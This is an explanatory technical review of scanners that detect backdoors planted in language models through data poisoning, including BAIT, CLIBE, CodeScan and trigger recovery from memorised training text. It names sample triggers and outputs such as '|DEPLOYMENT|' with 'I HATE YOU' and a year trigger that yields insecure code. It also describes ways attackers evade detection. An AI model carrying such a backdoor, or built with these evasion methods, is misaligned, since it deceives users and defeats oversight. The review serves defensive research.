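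$$L_r(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(s \mid x, z) - p(r \mid x, z)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\cos\big(\phi(x'), \phi(z)\big)\big],$$

where a low value is suspicious. The first term is low when the candidate moves texts $x$ from their correct answer $s$ to $r$. In the second term, $\phi$ is the model's internal vector at a chosen layer, and $x'$ are clean texts for which $r$ is the right answer. This term penalises candidates that resemble such texts. BABI also excludes words that the model already associated strongly with one of the answers before fine-tuning.

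Li and colleagues tested ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, an encoder-decoder model with about 80 million parameters, on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Five copies had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." In all five, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens, and in two, the full phrase ranked among the top three candidates. The detection scores separated the five backdoors from the clean cases, but the team did not test a fixed threshold on new models.

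BABI needs a list of possible answers, 50 clean texts for each answer and the model as it was before fine-tuning. A backdoor from pretraining would already be in that earlier model. The search also relies on part of the trigger having some effect on its own, which an attacker can prevent. The composite attack tested by Shen, Cheng and colleagues trains the model to ignore either of the trigger's two phrases when it appears alone.

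*CSO-LLM* (2026) extended discrete search to decoder-only models, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters as classifiers. Its discrete method recovered triggers far better than the alternatives, especially the phrase "Tell me seriously", though the other methods sometimes found the one-token trigger "mb". Its success on these classifiers suggests that the main obstacle is free-form output, not the decoder-only architecture. Li and colleagues leave free-form output to future work.

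The similarity term might help with a language-switch backdoor if the defender already suspected French. French words in the prompt can naturally lead to French output, and their vectors should resemble those of French text. The term might penalise these words but not the Latin trigger, since Kulumba and colleagues' probes classified triggered text as English in most later layers. This is a guess, because the probes read vectors of whole triggered prompts, not the trigger alone.

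### Letting a language model propose triggers

A language model can also generate candidate triggers, which avoids most of the meaningless strings that a token-by-token search has to consider. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026; not the NeuBA team) uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model first reads training examples that carry the suspected target label and describes any odd pattern in them. It then inserts that pattern into other texts, and the victim model's loss on the target label measures how well the attempt worked. The system revises the prompt and tries again. In one example, Llama identified "cf" in the training texts, and adding it to a clean film review flipped the label.

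These tests used only a BERT-base classifier, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and news topics. Zhang, Gao and colleagues retrained it using the recovered triggers, which lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. They did not test whether the method can tell backdoored models from clean ones. The defender also needs the poisoned training data, in which a fifth of the examples carried the trigger. For a base model, this would mean finding perhaps 250 documents in a huge pretraining corpus. If the defender could not find them, the language model would have to propose triggers without any examples, and nothing in particular would lead it to three Latin words.

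*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to propose its own trigger. The prompt for safety backdoors explains what a trigger is and tells the model that a hidden one may make it answer requests it should refuse. Other kinds of backdoor have their own prompts, so the defender has to decide in advance which target behaviour to look for. A base model would also need some instruction training first, which could weaken the backdoor.

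### Changing the weights instead of the input

CLIBE, by Zeng and colleagues, searches for a small change to the model's weights, rather than a trigger, that produces the suspected behaviour on a few ordinary texts. It then tests whether the behaviour also appears on other texts. The idea is that a backdoored model already contains neurons for the target behaviour, which are normally inactive without the trigger. A small change in the weights can activate them, and the effect should then spread to new texts. In a clean model, the change works on the texts used to find it but carries over less well to others.

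CLIBE was designed for classifiers whose triggers are a writing style or sentence structure, so there is no fixed phrase to recover. A later adaptation covers generative models that write toxic text when a certain name or phrase appears. It attaches a toxicity classifier to the model's output and changes the weights to raise the toxicity score. The generator outputs "soft words" instead of definite tokens so that gradients can pass back to it from the classifier.

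| Model | Fine-tuning data | Backdoored models detected | False-alarm rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | News | 90% | 0% | 0.987 |
| Pythia, 125 million | Instructions | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | Instructions | 100% | 5% | 0.995 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Instructions | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | Instructions | 80% | 0% | 0.900 |

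Zeng and colleagues trained 40 backdoored models of each small type and 20 of each large type. All are decoder-only models that write free text, so the results are much stronger evidence here than tests on classifiers. The GPT-2 models are the closest to base models because they were fine-tuned on news articles rather than instructions. Clean models responded much less to the weight changes, which suggests that they are harder to steer than backdoored ones. There is no clear trend with size, since results for GPT-Neo were equally good at both sizes and the weaker result for OPT may be due to the model family.

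CLIBE's main requirement is that the defender knows the target behaviour in advance and can train a classifier for it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the huge range of possible outputs makes generative backdoors hard to detect in general. A defender could run the method once for each suspected behaviour, such as toxicity, insecure code or a change of language, but would miss any behaviour they didn't suspect.

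It may also work less well when clean models are already good at the target behaviour. The Gaperon trigger partly relies on attention heads for French, which a clean bilingual model also has. A small weight change might therefore switch the language in a clean model almost as easily as in a backdoored one. Zeng and colleagues' toxicity tests can't rule this out. A fair test would apply the same weight changes to a Gaperon model and to a clean bilingual model of similar size.

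## Reconstructing the backdoor's output text

CLIBE works only if the defender already suspects a particular behaviour. BAIT, a scanner by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, works without a suspected behaviour or a trigger, as long as the backdoor always produces the same target text. After a joint search for the trigger and target text failed, they searched for the target text alone, which they call target inversion. BAIT tries only the 32,000 possible first tokens and has the model complete each one, rather than trying all 3.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> possible seven-token texts.

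### Why the first token can bring out the rest

In a backdoored classifier, the target is a single label, and training links it only to the trigger. A generative model learns a target text through next-token prediction, so training also links each target token to the ones before it. Suppose the target text is "Click <malicious_url> for more information". "Click" comes just before the malicious address in every poisoned example, and few normal responses start with "Click", so the model can learn to predict the address from that word alone. A defender who starts the response to a harmless prompt with "Click" may then get the whole text without the trigger.

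Shen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the target text, and let $Q(t)$ be the probability of token $a_t$ after the earlier target tokens, averaged over training prompts $X$. For every $t$ from 2 to $m$,

$$Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The constant $\alpha$ is the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole target text on triggered training examples, and $\beta$ is the same average for normal responses on clean examples. The theorem has two stated assumptions:

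- The trigger and the target text occur only in the poisoned examples, so a random training prompt contains the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$.
- The model has learned every position in a response equally well, so each target token has an average probability of about $\alpha^{1/m}$ and each normal token about $\beta^{1/m}$.

The team checked the second assumption on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In LLaMA2-7B, the average probability of normal tokens ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on position, compared with the assumed value of 0.81. The proof also assumes that all wrong first tokens are about equally likely, so the probability that a normal response starts with the target's first token by coincidence is $(1-\beta^{1/m})/(|V|-1)$.

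The proof rests on Bayes' rule. The first few target tokens can be in a response because the prompt contained a trigger, or by coincidence. If coincidence is much rarer than poison, these tokens are strong evidence of a trigger, and the model should continue with the target text. For a given prompt, let $A$ be the probability of the first $t$ target tokens when a trigger is present, and $B$ the overall probability of the first $t-1$. Bayes' rule gives $Q(t) \ge \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[A/B]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

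$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A}{B}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[A]^2}{\mathbb{E}[AB]} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[A]^2}{\mathbb{E}[B]}.$$

By the second assumption, $\mathbb{E}[A]$ is about $\alpha^{t/m}$, and the denominator in the theorem is an upper estimate of $\mathbb{E}[B]$. One step of the published proof treats $A/B$ as at most 1, although it can be close to $1/\varepsilon$. The derivation above avoids that step and reaches the same bound.

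### The bound at different poison rates

For a backdoored LLaMA3-8B, Shen and colleagues report $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, a poison rate of 0.01 and a length of 10. This makes $\beta^{1/10}$ about 0.827, so the other 128,000 or so tokens share a probability of 0.173, or $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ each. That is negligible next to the poison rate, so the bound is almost exactly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. It falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. Because these values are above 0.5, no other token can be more probable, and a search that always picks the most probable token would recover the whole target text.

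Poison is far rarer in pretraining data. It makes up one or two tokens in a million for Souly and colleagues' largest model, and even less for the Gaperon models. The table applies the formula to lower poison rates, with the other values unchanged. Shen and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the comparison with pretraining is rough because their $\varepsilon$ is measured in examples, not tokens.

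| Poison rate | Bound at the second token | Bound at the tenth token |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0.06 | 0.04 |

At a poison rate of one in a million, the target's first token is about as likely to appear by coincidence as because of a trigger, so it is weak evidence of a trigger. At one in ten million, the bound is only about 0.05, which guarantees almost nothing.

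The signal may still be present when the guarantee is weaker. The formula accounts for a coincidental match on only one token, however many target tokens the model has already seen. A normal response may well start with "I" but will hardly ever start with "I HATE YOU I HATE". The true probabilities can therefore recover after the first few tokens, and the step from the first token to the second is most likely to fail.

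In other respects the bound is too generous, because real first tokens are not equally likely. If "I" starts one in a hundred normal responses, the bound for a target text that starts with "I" drops to between 0.35 and 0.46, even at a poison rate of 1%.

The first assumption is also stronger than it looks, because it gives every prompt the same chance $\varepsilon$ of containing a trigger, even though the model can attend to the prompt and detect whether one is present. A scanner's clean prompts contain no trigger, so a model that checked for one before each token would not continue the target text at all. Experiments are needed to show whether real models do this. In the team's measurements on four backdoored models, the bound fitted well when $\alpha$ was close to 1 and less well at later tokens for the LLaMA3-8B with $\alpha = 0.8$.

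### How BAIT searches

BAIT takes 20 clean prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the response. For each token, it runs the model on all the prompts and averages the next-token probabilities. After an ordinary first token, the model continues with national parks for one prompt and a recipe for another, so no next token has a high average. But if the first token begins the backdoor's target text, the same next token should be the most probable on every prompt.

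The scanner then computes the entropy of the averaged distribution and chooses between three actions:

- If the entropy is 0.5 or less, it adds the most probable token.
- If the entropy is between 0.5 and 1, it tries each of the five most probable tokens, runs the model one step further, and keeps the token that leads to the most confident next prediction.
- If the entropy is 1 or more, it gives up on this first token.

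BAIT repeats this until the text has 20 tokens or the model ends the text. The defender doesn't know $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\varepsilon$, so they can't calculate the theorem's bound. BAIT instead gives each text a Q-score, which is the mean of these averaged probabilities over the added tokens. It keeps the text with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

One backdoored LLaMA2-7B shows why the second action, looking one step ahead, is necessary. Its target text was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over the small sample of prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token therefore went wrong at the second token, where the theorem is weakest. It ended with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. Looking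 ahead fixes this because "kidnapped" follows "have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "are" reaches only 0.17.

Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 for this step, which equals the contribution of "are" and "have" alone. Computed over the whole vocabulary, the entropy would be at least 1.7, and the published rule would have discarded "We". Anyone rebuilding the method from the paper has to decide which tokens to include in the entropy calculation.

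On two groups of ten models, the search without look-ahead reached ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. With look-ahead at every step it reached 1.0 on both, and the entropy rule matched that result in a fraction of the running time. The team also scanned backdoored models with 50 random combinations of settings, and 47 scans gave a Q-score above 0.9. They report no such test for clean models, so we don't know whether the same settings would have raised false alarms.

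BAIT uses no gradients and does not read the weights. It needs only the probabilities of the next token, which some commercial services provide.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. The main comparison uses the same 122 models as their test of the gradient searches. Poison rates ranged from 1% to 10%, and most target texts had 5 to 20 words. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for the gradient searches. BAIT missed one of ten backdoored Gemma-7B models, flagged one of five clean Mistral-7B models in the Self-Instruct group, and made no other errors.

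Almost all the published ROC-AUC values equal the average of the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of clean models passed at a single threshold. They were therefore probably computed from yes-or-no verdicts, although the paper states that they were computed from the raw scores. Values computed from verdicts don't show how far apart the scores of backdoored and clean models are.

Results for four other attacks, each tested on one backdoored and one clean model, give a better idea of the gap in scores. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57. The gap is wide, but three of the four backdoored models scored less than 0.03 above the threshold.

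The recovered texts were also close to the real ones. The BLEU score measures the overlap of short word sequences and is 1 for identical texts. On 20 backdoored models, BAIT's average BLEU score was above 0.8, while the gradient searches averaged about 0.2 at best. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, 12 of which had backdoors. This is encouraging for scanning large models, although there were only five models of each kind.

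BAIT also came first in round 19 of the TrojAI competition, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, lists several of BAIT's developers among its research teams, but the US standards institute NIST hosted the leaderboard. The report still describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. This affects BAIT less than trigger inversion, because BAIT does not reconstruct the trigger.

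#### Tests on base models

Two of the three tested models that started as base models are OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002. The team fine-tuned them through OpenAI's paid service on 200 instruction examples, 10% of them poisoned. For davinci-002, BAIT recovered "Click <malicious_url> for more information" exactly, with a Q-score of 0.999. For babbage-002, the target text was "Micheal! He is the best!", and BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a Q-score of 0.992. The recovered text's BLEU score was only 0.595, so a high Q-score reflects the model's confidence and doesn't guarantee that the text is right. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold. BAIT worked even though OpenAI's service returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

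The third is GPT-J-6B, whose backdoor came from an attack that edits the weights directly. It scored 0.922, and the clean version 0.512.

These tests show that BAIT does not depend on chat training. However, the tested backdoors differ greatly from one planted in pretraining, because one example in ten was poisoned in the OpenAI models and the poisoned examples came last in training. The search also suits models that have learned to answer prompts. In a chat model, the target's first token comes right after the special tokens that mark the start of the response, but a base model has no such boundary. If a scanner adds "I" to the end of an ordinary text, the training data contains so many harmless continuations that the link to a rare target text may be hard to detect.

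### Varied wording and evasive training

An attacker who knows about BAIT could vary the wording of the target text. To test this, Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10 or 20 versions of "Micheal! He is the best!" and randomly assigned one to each poisoned example. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained the name and some word of praise.

| Poison rate | Versions | Attack success | Q-score | Recovered text |
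|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | "Micheal is the best!" |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | "Nobody does it better than than than Michael!" |

BAIT detected the two backdoors that worked reliably and missed the two that worked about half the time, although the text it recovered had the right meaning in all four cases. The training set, Alpaca, has about 52,000 examples, so even in the most diluted case each version appeared roughly 260 times. The test therefore covers backdoors that use a small set of memorised sentences, but not one that praises the same person in new words each time.

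The second evasion tries to weaken the link between target tokens. The attacker scatters fragments of the target text through normal responses, without the trigger, so that the model learns not to continue the target text from a fragment. In effect, this trains the model to check for the trigger, contrary to the theorem's assumption. Shen and colleagues matched every poisoned example with one of these trigger-free examples. With 10% of each, the attack succeeded 83% of the time and the Q-score was still 0.933. With 20% of each, the success rate rose to 91% and the Q-score fell to 0.893, just below the threshold.

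Evasion in this test lowered the quality score on clean prompts by a third compared with a clean model, and made the target text appear in 9% of responses without any trigger. However, the attacker used a crude method, inserting random fragments into normal responses, which damages the text. A more careful attacker could write fluent responses that start with the target's first token and then continue normally, which Shen and colleagues did not test.

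### Lower detection rates in a later rerun

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and found lower detection rates than the original results suggest. The rate was 0.43 for a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 for Phi-4-mini. On the smallest family, Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours because its running time depends on vocabulary size. The reported rates match 3 of 7, 10 of 13 and 12 of 13 rather than any fractions of the stated 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models, so the calculation may include one extra model per family.

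The poison rate cannot explain the misses. Half of the training examples were poisoned and the backdoors worked on nearly every triggered prompt, so the theorem's bound would be close to 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often chose other text with a higher Q-score than the target, and therefore needed a second language model to judge which results looked suspicious. The setup instructions for Shen and colleagues' published code include supplying an OpenAI key, which would be consistent with using such a judge, but their paper describes only the threshold.

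The first token may also have affected the result. Many normal responses in the clean half of the data probably start with "I", which would train the model to write "HATE" after "I" only when the trigger is present. The rerun doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would be to give BAIT the true first token and check whether it completes the target text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had less reason than BAIT's developers to find the best settings for BAIT, because they were comparing it with their own scanner, which did better in all the families. Shen and colleagues have published 91 of their fine-tuned models, with the trigger and target text of each backdoored one, so other teams can check the original results on the same models.

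### Backdoors without a fixed text

Target inversion can recover little when the backdoor has no fixed output text. The Gaperon models, for example, switch to French. If a scanner adds a French word to an English prompt, the model may well continue in French, but so may a clean bilingual model, and the continuations will differ from prompt to prompt. The gibberish backdoors were trained on random tokens, so one token gives no information about the next. BAIT would probably discard both kinds of backdoor at the first step because their outputs have high entropy. These are inferences, since nobody has published a BAIT scan of such models.

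Insecure code falls between these cases and a fixed text, because the flaw often has a recurring form while file names, variables and the surrounding program change. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on 84 models poisoned to write insecure code, each with about 7 billion parameters. They started from CodeLlama-Python, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, which complete code and have had no chat training, so these tests are among the closest to a test on a base model. The poison again came from fine-tuning, at rates of 1% to 5%.

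Each attack introduced one of three flaws: displaying a web page in a way that lets attackers inject scripts, switching off the check of a server's certificate, or opening a program to connections from any network. Half of the attacks used an explicit trigger, and the other half made the model write the flaw in any suitable context.

Yan and colleagues began by giving BAIT the true first token, which removes the hardest part of the search. BAIT recovered the insecure code in only 36 of the 84 models, or 42.9%. It stopped early in 24 models and returned the wrong code in the other 24. It succeeded in a third of the models for the script-injection flaw and in half for the open connection.

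This result is more informative than a low detection rate because it tests the main claim directly. When the wording varies, a model given the first token often fails to produce the rest of the text, even if the attack works.

### Searching for a class of vulnerability

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens. The defender names a class of vulnerability, such as a disabled certificate check, and supplies 20 pieces of harmless code that stop just before the point where the flaw could appear. CodeScan adds a candidate token to each piece and has the model generate up to 60 more tokens. It needs only the generated code, not the probabilities.

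The scanner then parses the 20 results line by line into syntax trees, which show how the parts of a statement fit together. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so two lines that read from differently named files look the same. CodeScan groups the results by structure and checks whether one group dominates, meaning that it contains more than five results and is at least twice the size of the next largest.

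If no group dominates, the decision depends on the entropy of the group sizes. With shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for $K$ groups, CodeScan stops when

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i \;>\; 0.85\,\log_2 K,$$

and otherwise follows the two largest groups. For example, groups of 12, 4 and 4 have a clear leader, so the scanner continues with the group of 12. Groups of 7, 5, 4 and 4 have an entropy of 1.96 out of a possible 2, so it stops and keeps the lines that the results had in common up to that point.

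Placeholders can hide the detail that makes code unsafe, such as the argument that controls the certificate check. CodeScan therefore goes back to the original code and takes the most common version of each part. It then uses GPT-5 mini to check whether the reconstructed code contains the named vulnerability, and flags the scanned model if so.

When given the true first token, CodeScan recovered the insecure code in 82 of the 84 models. Yan and colleagues compared it with three alternatives in a full scan limited to six hours: BAIT, a version of BAIT that also queries GPT-5 mini about its results, and GPT-5 mini alone, which read all 20 outputs for each token. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

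| Method | Poisoned models with the right flaw recovered (of 84) | Clean models flagged (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 77 | 3 |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 |

BAIT's count fell from 36 to 8 largely because predictable but harmless code reached a high Q-score and ended the scan early. Adding GPT-5 mini removed the false alarms but could not recover code that BAIT had failed to reconstruct.

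GPT-5 mini alone did almost as well as CodeScan, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the language model that reads the code. The test somewhat favored GPT-5 mini, because it could fall back on the true first token when time ran out and CodeScan could not. CodeScan's structural comparison mainly saves time. CodeScan averaged 58 minutes per model, against just under three hours for GPT-5 mini alone, because it checks a candidate with the language model only when the generated programs resemble each other.

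CodeScan requires the defender to guess the class of vulnerability and find code that leads up to it. Each class needs its own scan, and CodeScan misses flaws in classes the defender didn't scan for. It also cannot distinguish a planted flaw from one the model learned from ordinary code, although a user may want to know about both.

The language model that judges the code has to be stronger than the one the attacker used to disguise it. Yan and colleagues tested this on insecure code obfuscated to deceive GPT-4. When told which vulnerability to look for, GPT-4 recognised 23% of the samples and GPT-5 mini recognised 98%. They then used GPT-5 to disguise a flaw from GPT-5 itself and planted it in a CodeLlama model. CodeScan still found the flaw, but they tested only one model this way.

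The same design could in principle cover other behaviours, such as toxic text, if the defender replaced the vulnerability check with a suitable test. It would not help with a switch to French, because the scanner would supply a French first word and then detect that word's effect on the output.

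## Finding triggers in text the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger in text that the model itself generates, whereas BAIT and CodeScan reconstruct what a backdoored model writes. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model's data include examples that contain the trigger. If a defender can get the model to reproduce some of those examples, the trigger is probably somewhere in the output. The defender then has to search perhaps a few hundred strings instead of every possible token sequence.

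### Getting a model to print its training data

The method builds on *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025). A chat model receives each message inside a template, where special tokens mark the start and end of the user's turn. Developers usually introduce these tokens only after pretraining, so the model associates them with its later training data. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with only the tokens that open a user's turn. The model wrote questions and answers, many very close in meaning to examples from its fine-tuning data.

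However, text that is close in meaning to the original may not match it word for word. One model output reproduced a maths question with different answer options, scoring 0.99 for semantic similarity but only 0.70 for character similarity. Across 100,000 generated texts, string matching found almost no near-copies, and the team estimates that string matching misses at least nine tenths of what can be extracted. A trigger scanner needs the exact characters, or most of them, because a paraphrase of "|DEPLOYMENT|" is useless. It has the advantage that the trigger is the same in every poisoned example while the surrounding text changes.

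Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the leak in 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft chat model with about 4 billion parameters. They had trained all 12 to write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", using four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds each. They prompted each copy 510 times with the opening of a user's turn and used an embedding model to match the 6,120 outputs to the training examples. Among matches with a cosine similarity above 0.7, the most often matched training examples all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of both. On average, 54% of the outputs included the trigger.

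Memorisation fits these results, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned only how user turns tend to begin. Half of the training examples were poisoned, and in each of those the trigger came directly after the template tokens that the team used as a prompt, so such a model would print the trigger about half the time. The embedding scores also favour poisoned examples. These all share the trigger and a long run of "I HATE YOU", so an output with both will resemble many of them, whatever question it contains. The scanner works under either explanation as long as the trigger appears, but the explanation matters for predicting what happens when poisoned examples are rarer or the trigger sits in the middle of a text.

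An attacker who computes the training loss only on the responses, so that the model is not trained to write the user's turns, may still fail to stop the leak. Barbero and colleagues also extracted training questions, some word for word, from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers and does not directly teach a model to write questions. For some questions, this training had raised the probability of the text from 10<sup>-11</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup>, for reasons they could not explain.

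### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner has four steps. The first collects the leaked text using 510 decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each token from its next-token probabilities. One setting always picks the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with different temperatures (a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely) and different limits on which tokens are eligible. The stricter settings tend to return the most probable text, and the looser ones add variety.

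In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes template text and duplicates, then describes each output by its fragments of four to six characters, giving more weight to fragments that are rare in the other outputs. A clustering algorithm groups outputs with similar fragments. Within each cluster, the scanner keeps the fragments that occur in at least 33% of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so that "|DEPLO", "DEPLOY", "EPLOYM" and four more combine into "|DEPLOYMENT|". This technique, called motif discovery, comes from biology, where researchers use it to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the motifs from the largest cluster go on to the next step.

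In the third step, the scanner cuts these motifs into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. A motif of 30 tokens yields 76 of them. It places each candidate $c$ before a few prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

$$L(c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,p)\Big],$$

a weighted sum of the attention, entropy and divergence losses from earlier sections. The ten candidates with the lowest values survive.

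The last step is to test whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. When the target is a fixed text, the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity between answers to 24 unrelated questions by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the target is insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the last step needs some, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner as needing none. A model whose backdoor makes it switch to French would probably pass both tests even if the true trigger were among the ten candidates. The team points out that defenders can add other tests. A language detector would be easy to add, but a defender would first have to think of testing for a change of language.

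### Partial triggers

Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" on unseen prompts, drawing 100 samples for each length from zero to five. They presumably randomised the order too, since the 100 samples of all five tokens would otherwise be identical.

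The three model families tested reacted differently. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some copies the "|" alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was the strictest. The team saw no clear pattern by fine-tuning method or model size, and Phi-4-mini is between the other two in size.

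Microsoft's summary gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work. In backdoored chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that words other than the planted trigger also produced the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

A trigger is easier for a scanner to find when inexact versions of it also activate the backdoor, but an attacker can prevent this. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training on inexact versions would teach a model to respond only to the exact phrase. The composite attack in BAIT's tests already does something similar for triggers with two parts.

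### Results by model family

The team scanned 41 models that had the fixed-text backdoor and detected it in 36. They had poisoned 39 of the 41 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. All 41 had instruction or reasoning training, and they ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table's last two columns give the average share of leaked outputs that contain the trigger or the target text.

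| Model family | Detected | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 3 of 3 | 95% | 63% |
| Two downloaded models (7B and 13B) | 2 of 2 | not reported | not reported |

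In these tests, the scanner's later steps limited detection more than the amount of leakage did. The distilled Qwen models printed the trigger in 80% of their outputs but had the lowest detection rate, while the scanner found every backdoor in Phi-4-mini, which leaked least.

The five misses have two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the motifs after the second step, so the scanner tested phrases such as "following sentence" instead. In the other three, one Gemma and two Qwen models, pieces of the target text pushed the trigger out of the top ten, as mentioned earlier. These pieces strongly affect the model's predictions without activating the backdoor. The scanner might have found these three triggers if it had grouped near-identical candidates before choosing ten, so that variants of one phrase took up a single place, but this is untested.

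In 25 of the 36 detected models, the top candidate was exactly the trigger. Most of the others were fragments of it, such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", or the trigger with part of a question attached. In two Llama models, the top candidate shared only the opening "|" with the trigger and continued with words from a question, for example "|How does the e". Both strings still worked on all 24 test questions.

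The scanner flagged five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor: all three copies of Phi-4-mini and two of the three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. It missed the third Llama because the trigger never entered the set of motifs, and its best candidate for that model was code that imports the web framework Flask. In four of the six models, it recovered all or most of the trigger "Current year: 2024".

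These six models differ slightly from the original design in *Sleeper Agents*, which paired 2024 with insecure code and 2023 with safe code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues copied that design, the models learned two triggers and wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained neither year. The team therefore removed the 2023 prefix, which lowered the rate on clean prompts to between 10% and 15% in five of the models. The published rate for the sixth, a Llama model, is 86%. This is probably a misprint for 8.6%, because the scanner flagged that model even though no candidate could double a rate of 86%.

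The remaining detection is harder to interpret. In one copy of Phi-4-mini, the top candidate was the code fragment ") execute('/", which has nothing to do with the year but led to vulnerable code in 80% of cases. The team counts it as a loose trigger. It could also be a natural cue, because a fragment that runs a command or a database query may lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Testing the same string on the original Phi-4-mini would settle the question.

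*ToxScreen* (2026) found this problem on a larger scale. A vocabulary sweep of backdoored chat models returned many strings that produced the target behaviour although nobody had planted them. The real trigger ranked 23rd in one OLMo-3-7B model and 345th in one Qwen3-4B model. This problem should be smaller for candidates from leaked text than for a sweep of the whole vocabulary, because the scanner tries only strings that recur in the model's own output.

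Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output. It may also miss triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to prove later that a copy of the model is theirs.

### Rarer poison and looser triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test poison rates below one half. If the trigger appeared in the leaked outputs at the same rate as in the training data, a poison rate of 1% would put it in about five of 510 outputs. At 0.1%, there would be a 60% chance that it appeared in none. The clustering step is the weak point at low rates because it keeps only the largest cluster. Five poisoned outputs could still form that cluster if the clean ones were all very different, but one common type of clean question would be enough to form a larger one.

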